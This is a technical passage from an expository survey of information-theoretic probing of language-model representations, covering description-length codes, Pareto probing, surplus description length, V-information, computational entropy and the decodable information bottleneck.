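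But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the message must also contain whatever he needs to reconstruct it. Otherwise, Alice could train a probe large enough to memorize every label and then send the labels in almost no bits. The description length is the length of the whole message. On average, it is at least $n$ times the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid R)$, so a short message requires high mutual information, but the message may still be long if the probe that uses this information takes many bits to send.

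### The variational code

Voita and Titov used two codes. In the variational code, Alice pays for the probe's weights directly:

1. Before Alice looks at the labels, Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture and on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over its weights.
2. Alice fits a second distribution, $\beta$, which gives a range of acceptable values for each weight instead of one exact value.
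3. Alice pays for the difference between $\beta$ and $\alpha$, and then for the labels as predicted by a probe drawn from $\beta$.

The total is

$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q_\theta(y_i\mid r_i)\right].$$

Sending exact weights would take endless digits, but many weights barely affect the predictions, so Alice can send those approximately. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the predictions require the weight to be 1 give or take 0.1, sending it takes 3.3 bits. If 1 give or take 0.5 is good enough, it takes 1.2 bits. A weight whose $\beta$ is the same as its prior takes no bits.

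Alice chooses $\beta$ to minimize the total, which is the usual training objective of variational inference. Voita and Titov chose a version that also removes neurons that take more bits to describe than they save, so they could inspect the size of the remaining probe.

### The online code

In the online code, Alice never sends any weights. Alice and Bob agree on the architecture, the training procedure and the random seed, and divide the labels into blocks that end at positions $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$. Alice sends the first block at the flat rate. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second. They retrain from the labels sent so far, Alice encodes the third block, and so on to the end:

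$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 q_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid r_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights learned from the first $t_i$ labels. Voita and Titov's blocks ended at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 percent of the data and so on, roughly doubling each time.

To see how this penalizes complexity, suppose "love" occurs 16 times, half as a noun and half as a verb, and two representations both determine its part of speech. The first sorts the occurrences into two groups, one of nouns and one of verbs. The second sorts them into eight groups of two, four of nouns and four of verbs. Both representations have 1 bit of mutual information with the part of speech.

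The probe counts the labels it has seen in each group. After $m$ labels from a group, $m_1$ of them nouns, it gives "noun" a probability of $(m_1+\tfrac12)/(m+1)$, a smoothed estimate that Grünwald and Roos suggest because a plain frequency can assign zero probability to a label that later occurs. Each block is split evenly between the two groups of the first representation, and the first eight labels include one from each of the eight groups of the second. The costs are:

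| Labels sent | Two groups: probability of the correct label | Two groups: bits | Eight groups: probability of the correct label | Eight groups: bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 9–16 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 0.75 | 3.32 |
| Total | | 5.10 | | 11.32 |

After all 16 labels, both probes pick the right label every time. But the second representation required more than twice as many bits, because the probe had to learn eight facts instead of two.

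Voita and Titov also split the online total into two parts. The first is the number of bits that a probe trained on all 16 labels would need to encode them, which is 1.32 with two groups and 4.21 with eight. The second is the remainder, 3.78 and 7.11 bits, which they treat as the code length of the probe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that, on a graph of the loss against the number of labels seen, this remainder is the area between the curve and its final level.

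The split is intuitive, but the message encodes only labels, not weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected remainder is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. This bound can be loose. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reports that the online estimate was typically several times larger than the estimate from a different scheme, in which a changing teacher model guides the learner. The split is therefore more reliable for comparing probes than for measuring their absolute description lengths.

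### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, in which every word has a randomly chosen tag. The data had about 950,000 training words and 45 tags. They deliberately chose a probe that had shown low selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and no dropout. ELMo's layer 0 gives each word a vector that ignores its context, and layers 1 and 2 add context. Codelengths are in kilobits:

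| Layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Variational, real | Variational, control | Online, real | Online, control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, the two accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. At the flat rate, either set of tags would need about 5.2 million bits. The variational code compresses the real tags by a factor of about 60 and the random ones by a factor of 11.

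Accuracy does not show this difference because it only measures the trained probe. The real tags follow rules that hold across many words, so the probe can learn them from a few examples and apply them to the rest. The random tags follow no such rules. If there are $V$ different words and each random tag has an entropy of $H$ bits, then any code needs at least $VH$ bits on average to send the control labels, however good the representation is. A large probe can memorize the table of words and their tags and still reach a high accuracy, but Alice has to send the information in that table.

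The sizes of the pruned probes show the same pattern. On layer 1, the variational code left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had shrunk their probes by hand to increase selectivity, whereas here training itself pruned the probe.

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. Voita and Titov describe accuracy as wrong in this case and codelength as right, but the accuracies correctly reflect what layer 0 contains. It identifies the word and nothing about its context, and the word fully determines the random tag but only partly determines the real one. The codelengths show that the random tags also take more learning, 267 kilobits against 163 for the real tags.

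### Stability across settings

To see how much the results depended on the probe, Voita and Titov repeated the experiment using probes with one or two hidden layers and five widths, from 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, the control task had higher accuracy than the real tags in eight of these ten settings and lower accuracy in the other two, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. On layer 1, the real tags' variational codelength stayed between 82 and 85 kilobits and their online codelength between 87 and 96.

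The control codelengths were less steady. The online codelength on layer 1 rose from 477 kilobits with the widest one-layer probe to 790 with the narrowest, so the ordering is stable but not every number is. Codelength also depended less on the random seed than accuracy did. The probe on layer 1 was more accurate than the probe on layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%), while their codelengths stayed well apart across five seeds.

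A second experiment replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices and covered seven tasks, including named entities and coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing). For parts of speech on layer 1, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with the random one, and the variational codelengths were 209 and 273 kilobits. The codelength for layer 0 was 483 kilobits. Even random mixing of context therefore helped the probe a great deal, as it had in Hewitt and Liang's experiments.

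Voita and Titov report that the two codes agree, which is true for large differences but not always for small ones. On coreference, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained layer 2 than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), but the online code was clearly shorter for the trained layer (55 against 65). The codes also gave opposite rankings of layers 1 and 2 for named entities and for relations between nouns.

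### Accuracy and complexity as separate scores

A probe's measured complexity depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the representation. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, objected that the variational code depends on the prior, and that a researcher could pick a prior that makes almost any probe look simple. The online code similarly depends on the training procedure. For example, a high learning rate may lead to a better final probe but worse predictions during training. Both codes also count what a new probe would have to learn, which may not matter for a trained network.

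They train many probes on a representation and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity, rather than combining the two into one number. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes form the representation's Pareto frontier. They compare representations by hypervolume, which for two scores is the area under the frontier within a fixed range of complexity. They recommend showing the frontiers too, because the area again combines accuracy and complexity into one number.

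One way to measure a linear probe's complexity is by the rank of its weight matrix, and another is by the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. For an MLP probe, one can shuffle the labels across individual word occurrences, train the probe on them, and use its accuracy on that training set to measure how much it can memorize. This differs from a control task, which gives every occurrence of a word the same random label and tests the probe on new text.

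The frontiers for part-of-speech tagging showed a problem with each of the older rules. The most accurate probes revealed little about what BERT had added. With the simplest probes, the best representation was a one-hot code, which encodes only the word's identity. When the nuclear norm was the measure of complexity, one-hot codes and fastText beat BERT at every level in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The set-up may explain part of the one-hot result, because the researchers trained the one-hot word vectors together with the probe but the norm counted only the probe's matrix.

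They blamed the task, because looking up each word's tag in a dictionary built from the training data was already 72% to 87% accurate, depending on the language. They therefore tried full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find every dependency edge in a sentence. In English, BERT's hypervolume was 0.57, fastText's was 0.40 and the one-hot code's was 0.32. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi fastText scored higher, with 0.27 to BERT's 0.25.

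Description length sets the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, which a frontier leaves open. It counts a bit used to describe the probe the same as a bit used to encode the labels. But the number of bits for the labels increases in proportion to the size of the dataset, while the number for the probe increases much more slowly. Grünwald and Roos give the complexity of a model with one unknown probability as about $\tfrac12\log n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. So the balance between the two depends on how many labels Alice has.

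### When more data reverses the ranking

This is the main objection to description-length probing. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a puzzle. Each input $x$ is a string of $d$ random bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain hidden positions are 1. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, which is sometimes wrong, and the other is the raw string $x$.

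Let $d=100$ and let the noisy copy be wrong 10% of the time. With the noisy copy, each label takes 0.469 bits to encode, the same conditional entropy as in the first "love" example, and more data doesn't reduce this. With the raw string, an ideal learner can treat each example as a linear equation for the hidden rule. A label takes 1 bit if its equation is new and 0 bits if it follows from earlier ones, so the total stops growing at 100 bits. After 100 labels, the total is 47 bits with the noisy copy and about 99 with the raw string. The totals are equal at about 213 labels, and after 1,000 they are 469 bits with the noisy copy and 100 with the raw string.

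Whitney and colleagues found the same reversal in ELMo, again for part-of-speech tagging. With 461 labelled examples, layer 0 had the shortest online codelength, at 885 nats, against 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 474,838 examples, layer 1 had the shortest, at 52,649 nats, followed by layer 2 at 65,469 and layer 0 at 92,403. Voita and Titov could not have seen this in their stability tests, because they varied the probe and the seed but not the amount of data.

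Their repair was to fix the goal instead of the dataset. The researcher chooses a loss $\varepsilon$ that counts as solving the task, and the surplus description length adds up the loss above that level:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\bigl(0,\ L(i)-\varepsilon\bigr),$$

where $L(i)$ is the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on $i$ examples. A simpler companion measure is the number of examples the probe needs to reach $\varepsilon$. If the data run out first, the method reports only a lower bound. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ nats, 461 examples were too few to rank ELMo's layers. With the full dataset, the surplus was 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, and layer 0 had passed 40,882 without reaching the goal.

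The ranking no longer depends on the size of the dataset, but it can depend on the tolerance $\varepsilon$. In the puzzle, the noisy copy ranks higher at a tolerance of 0.5 bits because it meets the tolerance immediately, while the raw string has a surplus of about 50 bits. At 0.1 bits, the raw string ranks higher because its surplus is about 90 bits and the noisy copy's is infinite. The researcher now has to state how good a prediction is good enough, which is easier to defend than letting the amount of data collected decide the ranking. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as $\varepsilon$. They acknowledge that the result still depends on the training procedure.

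The tolerance $\varepsilon$ can also keep the surplus finite. Whitney and colleagues first defined the surplus relative to the best possible loss and described it as bounded. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* argues instead that the surplus grows without limit when a probe has continuous weights, because more data keep determining the weights more precisely. This is correct for the first definition. For example, the surplus from estimating a single probability grows as $\tfrac12\log n$. The objection does not apply when $\varepsilon$ is above the best loss the probe can approach, because the loss eventually falls below $\varepsilon$ and the sum stops growing.

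Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a tolerance in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They take the online codelength and subtract the codelength of the same number of new labels under the final model, calculated from its measured test loss. If every label is drawn independently at random, the expected excess is zero, because nothing the model learns helps on new data. This doesn't apply to control tasks, where a memorized table of tags does help. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for fine-tuning, to distinguish training that draws out an ability a language model already has from training that teaches a new one. The measure depends on the training algorithm, which they consider desirable because some algorithms extract information from data more efficiently than others.

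### An agent with a prior and limited data

Bayesian mutual information, the revised measure by Pimentel and Cotterell, deals with the same problem by making the amount of data explicit. The online code adds up the agent's code lengths over the whole sequence of examples, whereas Bayesian mutual information measures how much the representation helps the agent at one point, after $N$ examples. Pimentel and Cotterell prefer it because it levels off as $N$ increases, while description length keeps growing.

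A false belief can make the benefit negative. Suppose $R$ and $Y$ are two independent coin flips, but the agent's prior leads it to expect them to match two times in three. Its expected log loss on $Y$ is 1 bit without $R$ and $-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac23-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac13\approx1.085$ bits with $R$, so the agent's information is −0.085 bits until it has seen enough examples to correct the belief.

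Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on datasets of 50 sizes, from one example to a whole treebank, and plotted the information against the dataset size $N$. In English, parts of speech were easier to extract from the language model ALBERT than from BERT or RoBERTa. Random word vectors gave much less information than fastText at first and slowly approached it as $N$ grew, as they should if both only identify the word. These curves weaken the case in *Pareto Probing* for harder tasks, since even part-of-speech tagging distinguishes between representations when data are scarce. However, the probes were not fully Bayesian, because each used the single most probable setting of its weights instead of averaging over all plausible ones. This may have exaggerated how badly high-dimensional vectors do with few examples.

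### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Most recent studies use the online code, which needs only an ordinary probe, trained repeatedly. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies it to phonological features in models of word formation. Its score is the flat-rate codelength divided by the online codelength, which makes scores comparable across languages with different sets of sounds. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses description-length probing to study gender information, on the grounds that ordinary probes are sensitive to their hyperparameters.

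The method also works on features that do not come from a hidden layer. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, examined explanations that score each word of a prompt by its importance to the answer. They trained a probe on the five highest scores to predict whether the model had answered from the supplied text or from memory, and reported the online codelength per example. They also computed mutual information, but added codelength because mutual information does not control for complexity and is prone to overfitting. The two measures showed similar trends.

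*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) probes Chronos, a time series model, and continuously updates one probe on a mixture of new and old samples instead of retraining it for each block. It combines the codelengths with control tasks and LEACE, a method that erases whatever a linear probe could read about a property. The paper uses erasure because a short codelength shows only that the representation correlates with the property, not that the property affects what the model does.

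## Information for an observer with limited computation

The methods so far treat a probe's limits as a source of error, a safeguard or a drawback. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) built those limits into the definition of information. Their measure, V-information, is a reduction in uncertainty, like mutual information, but for an observer who can use only certain prediction functions. Two layers can have the same mutual information with a property but different V-information about it.

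### The observer class and V-entropy

An observer class $\mathcal V$, which Xu and colleagues call a predictive family, is a set of functions that predict the property. Given a representation $r$, a function $f$ in the class returns a probability distribution over the labels, written $f[r]$. It also returns a distribution when there is no input, written $f[\varnothing]$. The V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that any function in the class can achieve or approach:

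$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right],\qquad
H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right].$$

V-information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R).$$

The definition uses an infimum because there may be no best function. For example, when a linear readout can separate the labels perfectly, its loss falls towards zero as its weights grow, but never reaches it.

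Suppose $\mathcal V$ is the class of linear readouts. Without an input, the readout's constants can match the label frequencies, so $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ equals the ordinary entropy $H(Y)$. The V-information is $H(Y)$ minus the lowest cross-entropy of any linear readout, and a linear probe estimates this difference. In the puzzle of the two signs, the V-information is 0 bits for linear readouts and 1 bit for a class of MLPs with two ReLU units.

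Whenever $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)=H(Y)$, the earlier decomposition of cross-entropy gives

$$I(Y;R)-I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,f).$$

Pimentel and colleagues regarded the divergence on the right-hand side as estimation error, but here it is the information that the representation contains and the observer cannot extract. Accordingly, in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) treat V-information as the right quantity to maximize when the predictors are limited, not as an estimate of mutual information. On this view, a linear probe and an MLP probe estimate different quantities, because each estimates the V-information for its own class of predictors.

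### The option to ignore the input

Xu and colleagues place one condition on the class. If some function in $\mathcal V$ can output a distribution $P$, then $\mathcal V$ must also contain a function $f'$ that always outputs $P$:

$$f'[r]=P\ \text{ for every } r,\qquad f'[\varnothing]=P.$$

They call this optional ignorance, because an observer who has the representation can still ignore it. A linear readout meets the condition, since setting its weights to zero leaves only the constants. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) note that most neural networks also meet it if none of their parameters are frozen during fine-tuning.

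Without this condition, V-information can be negative. Suppose "love" is a noun in 90% of its occurrences, and its representation is a single number, $+1$ or $-1$, that is independent of its part of speech. Without an input, the observer may choose any probability, and the best choice leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. With an input, the observer must use a readout that has a weight but no constant. Any weight that raises the probability of "noun" at $+1$ lowers it equally at $-1$, so the best weight is zero. The readout then always gives a probability of one half, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The observer therefore predicts worse with the representation than without it, and the V-information is $0.469-1=-0.531$ bits.

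The opposite error occurs if the readout has a constant term but an observer with no input must always give a probability of one half. The same useless number then appears to provide 0.531 bits.

Optional ignorance rules out both errors. For any $f$ in $\mathcal V$, let $f'$ be the function that always outputs $f[\varnothing]$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right]&=\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f'[R](Y)\right]\ \ge\ H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R),\\
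\text{so}\quad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)&\ge H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)\quad\text{and}\quad I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

If $R$ and $Y$ are independent, the V-information is zero. Any distribution that a function outputs for some $r$ is also available without an input, so seeing $r$ doesn't help the observer predict $Y$.

Enlarging the class can lower the two V-entropies but never raise them, so their difference, the V-information, could rise or fall. But if the smaller class can already match the label frequencies without an input, the V-entropy without an input stays at $H(Y)$, and enlarging the class never reduces the V-information.

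### Mutual information and R-squared as special cases

If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, the best one returns the true probabilities. The divergence is then zero, and V-information equals mutual information.

Another choice of class gives a familiar statistic. Suppose the property is a vector of $d$ numbers, and each function predicts a normal distribution with mean $Wr+b$ and a fixed variance of one half in every direction. Without an input, the mean can be any constant. The loss, now in nats, is

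$$-\ln f[r](y)=\lVert y-(Wr+b)\rVert^2+\tfrac d2\ln\pi.$$

The last term is the same with and without the input, so it cancels. What remains is the total variance of $Y$ minus the squared error of the best linear regression:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)=R^2\cdot\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y),$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance that the regression explains, and the trace adds up the variances of the $d$ numbers. If a single number has a variance of 4 and the regression leaves a squared error of 1, then $R^2$ is 0.75 and the V-information is 3 nats. Measuring the property in units half as large would quadruple this to 12 nats, because the class fixes the width of the predicted distribution. Mutual information would not change.

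### How computation creates usable information

V-information does not satisfy the data processing inequality. In the example of the two signs, with linear readouts, the original coordinates have 0 bits of V-information about whether the signs agree, and the ReLU layer computed from them has 1 bit.

The inequality also holds for losses other than the log loss. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves it for any loss with finitely many possible decisions, as long as the observer can use every decision rule. Applying a rule $g$ to $c(R)$ is the same as applying the combined rule $g(c(\cdot))$ to $R$. An observer who can use every rule can always apply the combined rule, but a restricted class may contain $g$ without containing it.

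If the class does contain $g(c(\cdot))$ for every $g$ in it, the inequality holds again for that $c$. For example, a linear readout of a linear map's output is also a linear readout of the original vector, so a linear layer cannot increase the information that linear readouts can extract. A nonlinear layer can increase it. Alain and Bengio found an increase of this kind in ResNet-50, where the error of linear readouts fell across the layers.

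*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes such increases as violations of the data processing inequality, while Zhang and colleagues say they are not, because processing only makes existing information more usable. They disagree mostly about wording, since the inequality still holds for mutual information and only the corresponding statement about V-information is false.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the point with encrypted messages. Suppose an opponent encrypts messages with RSA, a public-key system, and an analyst wants to predict some label of each message, such as its topic. The encrypted message $X$ determines the plain text $t(X)$, so both have the same mutual information with the label. But if $\mathcal V$ is a class of functions for processing natural language,

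$$I_{\mathcal V}(t(X)\to Y)>I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)\approx 0.$$

Decryption has made the information usable for this class.

However, the result depends on the class, and limiting how long its functions may run is not enough for the example to work. Decryption is fast with the private key, and the class of all fast functions includes one with this key already written into it. The infimum is over the whole class, including that function even if nobody could find it, so the encrypted messages would have about as much V-information for this class as the plain text.

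Xu and colleagues also tested V-information on 20-frame videos of moving handwritten digits, taking as their observer class a neural network that predicts one frame from another. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, just as every layer of a lossless network has the same mutual information with a property. But V-information was generally higher for frames closer together in time, and an algorithm that linked the most predictive pairs could recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart. The estimates became irregular for frames farther apart, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

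### One-way functions

Mutual information is symmetric, but V-information can differ depending on which variable is used to predict the other. Cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but, cryptographers believe, infeasible to reverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but no fast method is known for recovering them from the product with an ordinary computer. If $h$ is a one-way function and $\mathcal V$ contains all functions computable in polynomial time, Xu and colleagues conclude that $X$ has far more V-information about $h(X)$ than $h(X)$ has about $X$, because an observer limited to $\mathcal V$ can compute $h(X)$ from $X$ but cannot recover $X$ from $h(X)$.

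One-wayness alone does not guarantee such a large gap, though, because it only prevents the observer from recovering the whole input. Suppose a function scrambles the first half of a string with a length-preserving one-way function and copies the second half unchanged. The combined function is still one-way, but anyone can read half of the input from its output, so the V-information in the easy direction is at most about twice that in the hard direction. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves a weaker result for a related measure. For one-way permutations, which rearrange the strings of a given length, it shows that the uncertainty is greater in the hard direction by an amount that grows faster than the logarithm of the string's length.

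### Estimating V-information from data

The definition averages over the true distribution, which a researcher knows only through samples. Xu and colleagues therefore bound the error of the empirical V-information $\hat I_{\mathcal V}$, in which averages over $N$ labelled examples replace both expectations. Suppose every log probability lies between $-B$ and $B$. Then, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 0.5, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

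$$\left|I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)-\hat I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)\right|\le 4\,\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal G_{\mathcal V})+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $\mathcal G_{\mathcal V}$ is the set of functions that give the log probability of a label, $\log f[r](y)$, for each $f$ in $\mathcal V$. Its Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how well the class can fit noise:

$$\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal G_{\mathcal V})=\mathbb E\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G_{\mathcal V}}\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,g(r_i,y_i)\right|\right],$$

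where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. A small class cannot make its log probabilities follow random signs across many examples, so this term usually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. A class that can memorize every example can give a label a high probability wherever the sign is positive and a low one wherever it is negative. With discrete labels, whose log probabilities lie between $-B$ and 0, the complexity then stays near $B/2$. The first term of the bound is about $2B$, which is useless because the V-information itself cannot exceed $B$. A large class therefore needs enough labelled examples that it can no longer fit random signs.

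The second term can also be large. Suppose the class never gives a label a probability below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, so that $B=5$ nats. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the term is 0.27 nats, or 0.39 bits, which is more than twice the 0.16-bit gain that Pimentel and colleagues estimated for BERT in English. With a million examples, it falls to 0.04 bits. The bound covers the worst case, and actual errors are often much smaller.

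Estimates of mutual information lack a comparable guarantee in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues show that one popular estimator cannot exceed the logarithm of its batch size. Another has a variance of at least $(e^{I}-1)/N$ at its optimum, where $I$ is the true mutual information in nats and $N$ is the number of samples. At 10 nats, a standard error of 0.1 would take at least 2.2 million samples. These limits matter less for ordinary probing tasks, because a property with 45 possible tags cannot have more than about 3.8 nats of mutual information with anything.

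To estimate V-information, researchers fit a model on training data and measure its loss on held-out data. Zhang and colleagues did this with the language model T5-base on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to predict whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The full pairs provided 0.969 bits of V-information, and the words shared by both sentences provided 0.289 bits by themselves, which reveals a shortcut in the dataset. These estimates tend to be too low because training may not find the best function in the class. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* points out that they also assume the training and held-out data come from the same distribution.

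### Limits of the definition

Ordinary entropy obeys a chain rule, $H(X,Y)=H(X)+H(Y\mid X)$. The uncertainty about two variables is the uncertainty about the first plus what remains about the second once the first is known. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that V-entropy does not obey this rule in general. Researchers therefore cannot break the V-information of several representations into parts as they would with mutual information, and they need a separate definition for conditional V-information, which measures what a representation adds to a baseline.

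Xu and colleagues suggested that the rule might hold for a mathematically simple class, such as all functions computable in polynomial time. If it held in both orders, the total uncertainty would be the same whether the observer predicted $X$ and then $Y$ or $Y$ and then $X$. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives a reason to doubt their suggestion, because it shows that for one-way permutations the two totals differ under a related measure.

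*From Entropy to Epiplexity* also objects that V-entropy limits how long a function takes to run but not how long it takes to find. For example, an MLP can represent the rule behind the pseudorandom labels from the discussion of strong probes, so the V-information for a suitable class of MLPs is the full 1 bit. Yet every MLP that anyone could feasibly train would perform at chance. The estimation bound does not cover this failure, because it assumes that the researcher has found the best function for the sample and limits only the error from having too few examples.

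A low value also applies only to the class it was measured for. Some methods try to make decisions fairer by training features from which a classifier cannot predict a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age. Xu and colleagues trained features against one type of classifier and then tried to recover the attribute with others. The other types usually recovered more information about the attribute than the type used in training. In one case, a small MLP predicted the attribute with an AUROC of 0.857 from features that hid it from a classifier based on nearby examples. Comparisons between representations also depend on the class. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that two representations can differ for a rigid observer and be equivalent for a more flexible one.

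### Computational entropy in cryptography

Cryptographers studied observers with limited computation long before machine learning researchers did. Their measures describe how random something appears to such an observer. Vadhan (2019) emphasizes in *Computational entropy* that this can be very different from how random it is.

The best-known measure is pseudoentropy, which Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby introduced. A distribution has at least $k$ bits of pseudoentropy if there is a distribution with at least $k$ bits of true entropy that no efficient test can distinguish from it. A test takes a sample and outputs yes or no, and it fails if it outputs yes almost equally often for both distributions. Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output has at most 128 bits of entropy, because the seed determines it, but close to a million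 bits of pseudoentropy. According to *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023), this concept made it possible to prove that pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions do.

One variant, "metric" pseudoentropy, allows a different high-entropy distribution to fool each test, and it agrees with the original measure up to small changes in the size of the tests (*Computational relative entropy*, 2025). An earlier measure by Andrew Yao is based on how far efficient procedures can compress a sample and still recover it. In *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility*, Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin (2007) showed that measures based on compressibility and indistinguishability can differ when the observer also has some correlated information.

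The measures differ most when the observer has to guess the output. *Fully Quantum Computational Entropies* (2025) defines entropy by how well an efficient adversary can learn the outcome. For the generator above, an adversary can guess a seed and run the generator, which succeeds with probability at least $2^{-128}$, so by this measure the million-bit output has at most 128 bits of entropy. Log loss, like pseudoentropy, gives a much higher value. To predict well, an observer would have to give the generator's possible outputs far higher probabilities than other strings, and anyone could then use those probabilities to tell the outputs from random strings.

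Cryptographers' conditional measures can describe a property given a representation. For a balanced yes-or-no label, they nearly coincide with V-entropy, because the label looks random to every efficient test exactly when no efficient predictor does noticeably better than chance. But a cryptographer wants to guarantee that an adversary remains uncertain, which requires showing that every efficient test fails. A trained probe can show that a label is predictable, but if the probe fails, some other efficient function might still succeed.

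### The decodable information bottleneck

Dubois and colleagues used V-information to train representations. They started from the information bottleneck, which trains an encoder to turn each input $X$ into a representation $Z$ by minimizing

$$-I(Y;Z)+\beta\,I(X;Z).$$

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalizes information about the input, to discourage overfitting. But mutual information does not change when an invertible function scrambles $Z$, so a representation can score well even if no practical classifier could use it. The decodable information bottleneck replaces both terms:

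$$-I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)+\beta\,I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to \mathrm{Dec}(X,Y)).$$

The second term measures how much V-information $Z$ has about arbitrary new labels given to inputs that share an original label, such as pictures of cats. This is averaged over the possible labellings and over the original labels, though in practice Dubois and colleagues sampled three or four labellings. The procedure resembles Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, but they used random labels to judge the probe, whereas here training changes the representation until predictors in V cannot predict the arbitrary labels.

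Dubois and colleagues proved that this can prevent overfitting completely in an ideal case. Suppose the input determines the label, the first kind of V-information is as high as possible, and the second is zero. Then no function in the class can make different predictions for two inputs with the same label, so every classifier in the class that minimizes the training loss also achieves the lowest possible test loss.

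Researchers tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, by searching for the classifier that fitted the training data but did worst on new pictures. Its log loss was 10.23 without regularization and 1.41 with the new objective. The second term worked best when it used the same function class as the final classifier. The loss was 1.54 with a smaller class and 1.94 with a larger one.

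The second term also helped predict how well a trained network generalizes. Dubois and colleagues computed it for hidden layers of 562 image classifiers, using the architecture of each network's later layers as the observer class. The term's rank correlation with the gap between training and test accuracy was 0.471, compared with 0.385 for the best of four established measures on the same networks.

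Only the first term, ordinary V-information, measures what a representation contains about a chosen property. The second term measures how well the class can tell apart inputs that share a label, regardless of how they differ.

### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* asks how much structure an observer can learn from data. Consider all programs that can both assign probabilities to the data and generate samples within a time limit $T$. Let $P^\star$ be the one with the shortest total description, counting the program and the data encoded with it:

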